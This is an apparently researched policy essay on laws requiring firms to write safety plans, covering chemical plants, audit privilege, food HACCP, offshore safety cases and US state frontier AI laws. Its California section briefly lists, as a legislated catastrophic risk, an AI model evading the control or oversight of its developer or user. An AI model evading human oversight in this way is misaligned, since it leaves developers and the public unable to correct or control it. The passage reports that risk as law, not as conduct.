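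The managers can avoid this by writing that the plant tests its detectors "regularly". They may still test just as often, but outsiders can no longer tell whether they have kept their word. A later manager could cut the tests to two a year without clearly breaking a promise.

A legislature can reduce this pressure by keeping the plan confidential or by letting the firm depart from it, but each choice makes the firm less accountable.

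| | Firm must follow the plan | Firm may ignore the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read it | Outsiders can report a breach, so the firm has reason to promise little | The firm can aim high, and risks only embarrassment if it fails |
| Only the regulator can read it | The firm risks less by making precise promises, but outsiders depend on the regulator to notice a breach | The firm can be candid, but outsiders cannot hold it to anything |

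The confidential Massachusetts toxics plans belong in the bottom right cell. American meat plants' HACCP plans belong in the bottom left, because inspectors can read them but plants do not have to publish them. Keeping a plan from the public does not solve the $2 million problem in the bottom left cell, because the regulator that can impose the cost still reads the plan.

### Who can read a chemical plant's risk plan

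American chemical plants must follow their risk management plans, but officials have repeatedly changed their minds about who else may read them. A plant that holds more than a threshold amount of a dangerous chemical must send its plan to EPA. One part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates how far the harm from an accident could spread beyond the plant.

In 1999 Congress ordered the government to study what would happen if these analyses went on the internet. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a summary of the resulting rule by EPA and the Department of Justice, reports that public access would give firms a reason to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would make deliberate attacks more likely.

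The agencies therefore kept the most sensitive data offline and planned to publish the rest of each plan. Anyone who wanted to read a full analysis had to visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, show photo identification and sign in. Visitors could take handwritten notes but could not make copies. They could read the analyses of up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, plus those of plants that might affect the area where they lived or worked.

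The agencies also found a way to warn people without releasing the analysis. Residents could submit an address and learn whether a plant accident might reach it, but they had to make a further enquiry to find out which plant. The government's study had found that people were far more likely to be interested in information that someone had already interpreted for them.

Reading rooms were a poor substitute for publication. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the rules again, acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. EPA had also restricted access to its whole database of plans, although Congress had restricted only the off-site analyses.

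In 2017 EPA issued a rule requiring plants to give hazard information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request. Most of the rule's main provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In 2019 EPA repealed the duty to answer requests, reasoning that an attacker could choose a target by combining facts that were harmless separately.

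A 2024 rule restored this duty toward people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. EPA chose that distance because 90 percent of the worst-case toxic releases would stay within it. On 1 March 2024, the agency also put much of the data online in a public tool with a map. It had taken the tool down by late April 2025 (Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool*, 2025). The tool had covered nearly 12,000 plants. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal, citing security.

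In February 2026 EPA proposed to end the plants' duty to answer requests and to publish the information through the tool instead. The tool would have no map, and users could search only by county or plant name. EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently instead. In August the law firm Spencer Fane still described the rule as a proposal in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

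In comments on the proposal, the Heritage Foundation (2026) warned that too much transparency can help terrorists, criminals and hostile states choose targets. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) objected that EPA had not justified the limits and that they would put emergency crews, workers and neighbours at unnecessary risk.

There is little evidence on the security risk. EPA says it knows of no new data linking the release of such information to crime. It also cites a database of deliberate acts against chemical sites that records no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This is somewhat reassuring, but the public could not easily get the most sensitive data for much of that period. One successful attack could also do more harm than many accidents.

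The evidence of benefits is indirect too. EPA cites reviews which found that people who receive information before an emergency know more about what to do and are more ready to do it. These reviews cover how neighbours behave, not whether plants become safer. In 2000 EPA found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents, but this was a forecast. The cost looks modest. EPA estimated that the 2024 duties to share information would come to $12.8 million a year, or about $1,100 per plant.

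The proposed tool would list each plant's chemicals with their safety data sheets, its past accidents, its emergency arrangements and its scheduled exercises. Very little of this covers the plant's promises to prevent accidents. A neighbour could learn that a plant stores chlorine and has leaked it before, but not how often the managers have promised to inspect the tank. The tool would therefore help residents prepare for an accident, but not notice when a plant breaks its plan. Plants could publish many of their maintenance promises without revealing information useful to an attacker, such as how far a gas cloud would travel.

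It is sensible to protect real secrets by splitting a plan into a public version and a full version for officials, as American regulators also do with banks' living wills. But outsiders then depend on the officials who hold the full version. EPA's proposal refers people who want more information to their local emergency planning committee. A 2023 survey of states counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so up to a third of the committees may be unable to respond.

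### Protecting what a firm finds in its own audit

To encourage firms to look for problems, some American states limited how others could use the results. The campaign for such laws grew stronger after Colorado took enforcement action against the brewer Coors over violations the company had found in its own environmental audit. Firms argued that enforcement like this punished them for auditing themselves.

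Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, distinguish a firm's incentive to test for violations from its incentive to correct them. Fining the firm for what an audit reveals may strengthen its incentive to correct violations but weaken its incentive to test for them.

By the late 1990s more than 20 states had laws granting audit privilege, immunity or both. Privilege keeps an audit's contents from the public or the regulator and bars their use as evidence. Immunity generally waives the penalties for violations that a firm finds in an audit and reports. EPA opposed both. It argued that privilege shields evidence of wrongdoing and interferes with the public's right to know about hazards, according to a court decision quoted by the law firm Adams and Reese.

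The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing plants to test whether state audit laws worked. In *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, Stoner and Miller (1999) report that 78 percent of plants in states with an audit law carried out audits, compared with 80 percent in states with neither a law nor a policy. Among plants that audited, 28 percent in states with a law and 29 percent in states with neither had ever reported a violation they found through an audit. Neither difference was statistically significant.

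Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which had paid for the survey but did not write the questions. Only 41 percent of the plants approached took part. The survey asked whether plants audited, not how thoroughly, so it could have missed a change in candour. Fear that officials would use the audit results was the second most important reason plants gave for not auditing.

A later study found that the laws did affect pollution. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, controlling for national trends and lasting differences between industries and states. They estimated that privilege cut toxic emissions by 8 to 16 percent of the average, depending on the model, and that complete immunity raised them by 4.5 to 12 percent. The published version, Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*,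 reports effects in the same directions.

Their explanation is that privilege, which protects a firm's findings, encourages firms to investigate while leaving them liable for the pollution. Complete immunity also encourages investigation, but it removes so much of the penalty that firms take less care to prevent violations. However, the study did not measure auditing, and the survey found no increase in it. Privilege may have made audits more thorough without making them more common, or something else may have changed in the states that adopted it. The factories also reported their own emissions. It is still reasonable to conclude that privilege is safer than complete immunity.

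If an audit is privileged, the people at risk may never see it. EPA preferred to reduce the penalty for firms that came forward. Under a 1995 policy, it stopped seeking the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the firm found the violation itself, reported it promptly and corrected it. The agency could still take back any significant profit from breaking the rules, and the policy excluded repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

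Stoner and Miller describe how EPA combined this kind of leniency with a threat. In Missouri, most stone-crushing companies had not carried out required tests of their dust emissions. EPA gave them three months to come forward and pay a reduced penalty. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid an average of about $20,000 each. EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and the last of these cases ended in a penalty of about $400,000. EPA also offered leniency to 22 steel mills in the Midwest and announced that inspections would follow, and 12 mills disclosed violations.

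These programmes had no comparison group, but they fit the theory of penalty defaults well, since firms had little to lose by disclosing and took a risk by staying silent. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* reports that firms which voluntarily reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Firms that volunteer may be more conscientious to begin with, so a compulsory scheme might not work as well.

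### Making promises precise and statements honest

A law can also limit vagueness by listing what every plan must contain. Massachusetts asks firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, and managers and inspectors can easily read that word differently. EPA's chemical accident rule is more specific. It requires a plant's operating procedures to give clear steps for startup, normal operation, emergency shutdown and several other situations, and it requires refresher training for workers at least every three years.

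A list like this stops a firm from leaving out emergency shutdown, but not from describing it badly. Fish processors had such a list, and many of their plans were still seriously deficient. The law could make the chemical plant in the earlier example state how often it tests its gas detectors, but the managers could write "once a year" unless the law also set a minimum frequency. Coglianese and Lazer warn that each added detail makes a plan easier to enforce but leaves the firm less freedom to fit it to its own operations.

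Another approach is to let a firm change its plan or reject advice if it publishes its reasons. A manager can then promise monthly tests without fear of being bound to them forever, and readers can judge the firm's reason for dropping them. California's law on frontier AI takes this approach when developers revise their published safety frameworks.

EPA's 2024 chemical rule applied a similar idea to safety recommendations. Many plants follow the engineering codes that were in force when they were built. If a plant declined a recommendation to close a safety gap between its old code and the current one, it had to record its reasons and give them to nearby residents who asked. EPA proposed in 2026 to drop both duties, so there has been little time to learn whether they work. Having to disclose every refusal could also backfire by giving firms a reason to discourage their engineers from putting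 recommendations in writing.

Whistleblower protection deals with firms that write a good plan and then falsify their records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who thought food companies had little reason to keep honest records unless the law protected employees who spoke up. A worker who knows that nobody took an oven's temperature can expose a false entry that an inspector would accept. Publishing the plan helps these workers because they can point to the promise the firm has broken. But they cannot report a hazard that nobody in the firm has investigated, so whistleblower protection does not replace a duty to investigate hazards. This case for protection rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

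The law can also punish false statements without punishing missed targets. Suppose a refinery publishes a plan saying it replaced 40 valves in May and aims to halve its leaks within three years. If it replaced only ten valves, the regulator can fine it for lying. If leaks fall by only a third, it has to explain why but pays no fine. This lets managers set an ambitious target without making the refinery liable for missing it.

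American securities law makes a similar distinction. Since 1995 it has protected many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits if the company identifies them as forecasts and warns investors what could go wrong. False statements about present facts are not protected. The weakness of this approach for safety plans is that a firm can sincerely intend to meet its targets and still miss them all. The law therefore still has to make essential safeguards binding, such as a minimum number of detector tests, and be lenient only about goals that go beyond them.

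### Plans written for show

Some scholars doubt that better drafting rules can solve the problem, because a firm may gain more from looking safe than from being safe. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that did not define compliance. Many created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Judges came to treat the existence of such policies as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

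The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec criticised corporate compliance programmes on related grounds, calling them "cosmetic compliance". If courts and regulators go easier on a company because it has a code of conduct and a training course, the company has a reason to adopt them even if they prevent no misconduct. Coglianese and Lazer see the same temptation in voluntary environmental programmes, where some firms will want the benefits of taking part while continuing to pollute.

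Publication could make this worse, since firms can use an impressive plan as advertising. But even a thin public plan creates a dated record of what managers said about their hazards, which the firm cannot easily take back. If a tank that the plan never mentioned later explodes, the managers have to explain whether they failed to look for the hazard or chose not to disclose it. Readers can also compare the plan with next year's version and see which promises the firm has dropped.

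Such a record can outlast the official source. After EPA removed its chemical data tool, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters added a map to its own website showing the plants and their distance from schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. Parents can use the map to see that a plant is near a school, but not whether its managers are following their plan.

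Edelman's findings also suggest that a written plan can protect the firm. After an accident, the firm's lawyers will produce the plan as proof that it took safety seriously. A court that accepts the plan's existence as proof rewards the firm for having written it. But if the court asks whether the managers kept the plan's promises, and whether those promises covered the hazards they knew about, the plan can be used against them.

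## Whether required planning has reduced harm

To find out whether requiring firms to plan makes an industry safer, researchers need data on the harm and a group of similar firms that didn't have to plan, and few have had both. According to the *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the National Academies' 2018 study, many claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are anecdotal, and systematic research on what works is lacking.

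The comparison group matters because firms often improve for other reasons. In 1998 EPA launched a voluntary programme to encourage better environmental management among metal finishers, and some 300 firms joined. Their pollution was lower than in 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements came before the programme began, according to Coglianese and Nash's summary of his research in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

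### Toxic releases in states that required plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws like the one in Massachusetts, requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested these laws by following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, in states with and without them, through the plants' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more than plants elsewhere. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less pollution in the first place.

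Coglianese and Nash report that an earlier version of the research estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. In a later study of the same register, the average plant released about 197,000 pounds a year. If the two groups of plants were similar and the 60,000 pounds is an annual figure, planning reduced releases by roughly 30 percent, which would be a large effect for a law that leaves every decision to the firm.

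The result has some weaknesses. The plants estimated their own releases, and a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen. The states also chose whether to adopt a law, and those that did may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways, as the history of the Massachusetts Act suggests. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Act to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic waste. By the late 1980s an environmental group looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed the planning law instead. Managers who had just escaped a ban had good reason to use fewer toxic chemicals, whatever the planning law required. Some of the effect Bennear measured may therefore come from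 such threats rather than the plans.

Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, reached a less favourable conclusion after studying plants owned by large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2001. Plants that had to plan adopted more pollution prevention practices, especially if they had used such practices before, but planning did not lead to meaningful cuts in pollution. She suggests that firms chose practices that improved their public image. Numerical targets for reducing toxic waste lowered releases only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

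Both studies found that planning changed what firms did, but they differ on how much pollution it prevented. This may be because they covered different firms. A large company probably has environmental staff who have already found the profitable changes, so it would learn little from a required plan. A small plant that has never measured its waste would learn more.

A third study covers a wider range of state programmes, including technical advice, grants, and fees or penalties tied to reporting. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed 6,486 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and estimated that a state programme cut the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 percent. Because these programmes did not necessarily require a plan, the estimate is only indirect evidence that planning reduces releases.

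More usefully, they found that plants also cut their releases when other plants in the same industry, in other states, had access to advice or training. If planning laws have a similar effect, some of Bennear's comparison plants were learning from plants that had to plan, and her estimate is too low. This spread of knowledge may also explain why Bui and Kapon found no significant direct effect in states that adopted programmes late, since plants there could already have learned the best ideas from plants elsewhere.

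The benefits probably shrink with time. The National Academies, citing Bennear and others, report that planning can turn into a paperwork exercise for at least some firms once they have dealt with the easier problems. Massey's survey in Massachusetts suggested the same. A legislature that wants cuts to continue may therefore later need to add measures such as the numerical targets and enforcement that worked in Ramirez Harrington's study.

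### Illness after the juice rule

Food safety researchers can measure harm more directly by counting people who fall ill. The best estimate comes from fruit juice, for which FDA required HACCP plans in stages between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses national records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. It applies difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group a rule covers over the same period. For example, if juice illnesses fell by 600 a year, but based on the comparison group they would have fallen by 100 without the rule, the estimated effect of the rule would be 500 fewer illnesses a year.

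They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. FDA had expected the rule to cost about $23 million a year once it was running, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*. That works out to $45,000 to $50,000 per illness prevented, which is easier to justify for an infection that destroys a child's kidneys than for an upset stomach.

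The estimate depends on few outbreaks. Vojdani and colleagues (2008) counted 21 juice outbreaks reported to the national authorities from 1995 to 2005, about two a year. One outbreak can sicken dozens or hundreds of people, so a single bad batch before the rule could account for much of the apparent improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to planning. In an account hostile to the rule, the Mercatus Center credits pasteurisation with solving the problem. The rule requires processors to reduce the number of the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice at least 100,000-fold, which they usually do by heating it. The juice rule therefore combines a plan with a performance standard. Minor and Parrett's result is good evidence for that combination, but weaker evidence for a plan whose limits the firm sets itself.

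The effect of required planning on meat safety is harder to judge. When the Department of Agriculture introduced its HACCP rule, it admitted that it could not predict how much illness the rule would prevent. The rule came with salmonella standards, and large buyers were making their own demands. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) attributes the safety of American meat and poultry partly to regulation and partly to investments that firms made for commercial reasons.

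In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a Texas beef grinder, Supreme Beef, just because its meat had failed the salmonella tests, since the bacteria might have been in the meat when it arrived. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) argues that the case weakened the department's power to enforce its rules. After the ruling, a plant could repeatedly fail the tests and still stay open, so any later illness figures reflect a weaker rule than the department designed.

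### Why disasters leave too little to count

Chemical plants have had to write accident prevention plans since the 1990s, but nobody has measured the effect on accidents as Bennear did for pollution. The federal rules applied in every state, so there were no similar American plants without them to compare. The best data come from Paul Kleindorfer, who analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Coglianese and Nash report that he found economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all influenced accident rates. His findings help explain why some plants have more accidents than others, but they do not show how many accidents the planning rules prevented.

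Other findings are discouraging. According to research cited by Coglianese and Nash, British sites with environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents. Some small American firms stored chemicals away from their plants to stay below the risk management rule's threshold. According to the National Academies, this increased the danger because some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions.

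Britain introduced offshore safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is a document in which the operator must convince the regulator that it has identified and controlled the serious hazards. Operators cannot start work without one, and inspectors spend days on a platform checking whether the crew follows it. Britain has not had a similar offshore disaster since, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that safety cases reduce harm, because such disasters were already rare.

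A hypothetical example shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose an offshore industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new rule halves the risk, to one every 40 years. If disasters occur independently, these are the chances of seeing none.

| Years observed | Chance of no disaster if the rule does nothing | Chance of no disaster if the rule halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 61% |
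| 40 | 14% | 37% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |

An industry could easily go 20 years without a disaster under a useless rule. Sixty years without one would be better evidence that the rule works, but by then the industry would be using different equipment. Even under the effective rule, there is a 78 percent chance of at least one disaster in 60 years, which critics would take as proof that the rule had failed. By contrast, if a rule halved injuries from 1,000 a year, regulators could see the effect within a year or two.

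Injury rates are not a reliable measure of disaster risk, though. The National Academies point out that a regulator can prevent falls and helicopter crashes without much effect on the combinations of faults that make a platform explode. Many offshore companies also work in several countries, and an American rule may change nothing at a company that has followed similar British rules for years. Researchers would therefore have to separate the American rule's effect from the effect of those earlier rules.

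Near misses are a more promising measure because they happen more often than disasters and involve some of the same faults. The American offshore regulator has set up a confidential system for reporting them. The National Academies think that such data could help a regulator monitor the effects of its rules, but may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as an enforceable standard. Companies also control how many near misses they report, so a rise in reports could mean either that their platforms have become more dangerous or that their staff are reporting more honestly.

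### Plans that failed when someone needed them

Investigations of particular disasters cannot measure the average effect of required planning, and they overrepresent failures because no one holds an inquiry into a plan that worked. But they can show what went wrong with a plan in more detail than statistics can.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that deal with events nobody knows how to control, such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. An organisation writes one to persuade the public and officials that it can control the danger. The plan often compares the event with something more manageable, for instance by treating a giant spill as a larger version of the small ones that crews clean up every year. The writers may believe what they write, and they have no experience of the real event to correct them.

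The plans in Clarke's cases were inadequate because no one knew enough to write a good one. Better drafting, closer checking or larger fines would not have supplied that knowledge. An honest reviewer would have had to conclude that no adequate plan was possible. Under a harsh default, the activity would then stay restricted, which is a good argument for such a default. But the reviewer would have to be willing to reject every plan in an industry, and officials who want the industry to operate have reason to accept a fantasy document.

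The oil spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico fit Clarke's description well. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. American law required BP to have an approved response plan. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that part of the plan had been copied from a government website and discussed walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. BP had stated that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released at most about 60,000 barrels a day, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3 percent of the total. Four other oil companies had almost identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses.

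BP wrote a bad spill-response plan, and the regulator approved it in 2009 even though it mentioned walruses, an obvious error in a plan for the Gulf. A company could not operate without an approved plan, but approving a worthless one removed that threat. The plan dealt with cleaning up a spill, not preventing a blowout, and the regulator did not require offshore operators to have safety management systems until after the disaster. Deepwater Horizon is therefore evidence about response plans and the officials who approve them, but it provides little evidence about safety management systems.

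Safety cases have failed in a similar way. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably met a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case the year before that should have identified this risk. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. He concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

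All three protections failed here. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the safety case without reading the reports properly. The sanction was missing because the ministry both operated the aircraft and regulated their safety. No outside authority could ground the Nimrods until someone produced a sound safety case. Britain created a separate military aviation regulator in 2010, although it is still part of the ministry.

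Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have them written by people who know the equipment instead of outside consultants, so that crews and engineers could understand and use them. That remedy would work for the Nimrod, because an engineer could have found its dangers by tracing the pipes. It would help less with the plans Clarke studied, because even the people closest to the danger did not know how to control it.

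### Banks' own risk models before 2008

The financial crisis is the largest failure that critics link to letting firms manage their own risks. International rules agreed in 2004 let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered the biggest investment banks a similar option. A bank could leave the ordinary capital rule if the SEC approved its models and its parent company accepted SEC supervision. Five banks joined. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks, and two had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme that month.

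The models relied heavily on recent history, when American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. Banks also gained from any model that produced a low risk estimate, because they could then borrow more against the same capital. The legal scholar Erik Gerding has described this as outsourcing financial regulation to risk models.

Ford (2011) replies in *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* that most of the regimes behind the financial crisis were not enforced self-regulation, and that many were plain self-regulation or deregulation. She thinks that where regulators did leave interpretation to the industry, they did it so badly that the result hardly resembled the theory.

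Ford's reply is convincing for the many mortgage lenders and derivatives traders that nobody supervised closely. It is less convincing for the SEC's programme, which had a default rule, a way to opt out of it and an official who approved the substitute. But the default was not harsh, because the ordinary capital rule was a normal cost of business, and the supervisor was not strong enough to reject a powerful bank's model. This kind of defence also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because any scheme that fails can be dismissed as not a true example of it.

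Ford draws a more limited conclusion, that the crisis should make scholars study what enforced self-regulation needs in order to work. The problems she raises include the industry's political power and the way many small changes within a flexible rule can add up to a different rule. She also points out that the damage came from unknown risks rather than known ones. A system for managing known risks can miss such risks even when it works as designed.

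This evidence moderately supports required planning where harm is frequent and countable, as with toxic releases and contaminated juice. Support is stronger where the law also sets a standard that the firm must meet, but there is little support where harm is rare and catastrophic. This pattern fits poorly with the theory of Coglianese and Lazer, who recommend planning rules for harms that are hard to measure. The studies cover cases in which researchers found a usable measure, and a regulator using the same measure might have done as well with a performance-based rule.

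## American state laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The central requirement of each law is that the largest developers write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The harms that lawmakers fear most from advanced AI are rare and catastrophic, and the evidence that required planning works is weakest for such harms.

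California acted first. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener, as the news site Mission Local reports. The law took effect in January 2026.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, nearly four months to do that many. Only "large" developers of these models, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have to publish a framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reported when the law was new that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above the computing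 threshold.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition could cover a model that helped someone release nerve gas in a railway station, but it would not cover one that gave thousands of patients bad medical advice.

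The law requires the framework to cover ten topics. The developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its use of outside evaluators, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must explain how it handles the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Finally, it must say how it draws on published standards and keeps the framework up to date.

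The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company that has outsiders test every model and one that explains that it seldom uses outside testers would both have covered the topic. The law does not set a minimum amount of testing or a maximum acceptable level of risk.

But whatever the developer writes is binding. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A developer can therefore drop a promise that no longer makes sense if it explains why, but the explanation can apparently come after the change. For example, a developer could abandon a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. A court might still hold it to the old framework for those 30 days, but the text is unclear on this.

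When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require any official to check whether the redactions were necessary.

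Developers must also give California some information that the public cannot obtain through a records request. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies.

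A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. The law excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Proposition 65, by contrast, lets private citizens sue California businesses over warning labels, so those businesses face far more potential plaintiffs than AI developers do over their safety plans.

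SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who sees the company break a promise has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment reported at the time. Negotiations then brought it close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit requirement was also dropped after heavy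 industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Much of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, matches SB 53 word for word, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will share the office's costs, which may prevent the kind of staff shortages that hampered the FDA's inspections of fish plants. The office can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

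Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The law requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer is complying with its own framework. It also sets rules for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
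|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois dates come from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and the reporting rules come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states and will not want to run a separate safety programme for each.

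### No harsh default and no model plan

All three laws require developers to write and disclose a safety plan, but none imposes a harsh default that a developer can avoid by writing an acceptable one. In California, a developer without a framework faces a fine but can keep training and selling its models.

The fine is small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer expects an extra $2 million in profit for each day it has a new model on the market, and its framework calls for two more weeks of testing. Skipping the tests would earn it an extra $28 million, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only $250,000. The attorney general might count several violations in one release, since SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, and bad publicity could cost the developer more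 than the fine. But those losses are hard to predict, and a company facing close competition may risk them.

New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. This is a registration requirement, since the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer with a dangerously weak framework can complete it as easily as one with a good framework. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The clause would work as a penalty default only if developers also needed the state to approve their frameworks, and if the penalty for operating without approval were much higher.

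There is no official model plan either. A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but the laws do not choose a standard or require the developer's framework to protect the public as well as a standard would. The only equivalence test in SB 53 concerns incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, which developers may then follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California's law. New York copied this arrangement and added a requirement that the state receive a copy of each report.

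Without a model plan, officials have little basis for rejecting a poor framework. They can act if a developer omits one of the ten topics or breaks a promise, but a developer that covers every topic and promises very little appears to comply. Because the framework is both public and binding, developers have the same reason to write vague promises as the chemical plant whose plan says it tests its gas detectors "regularly".

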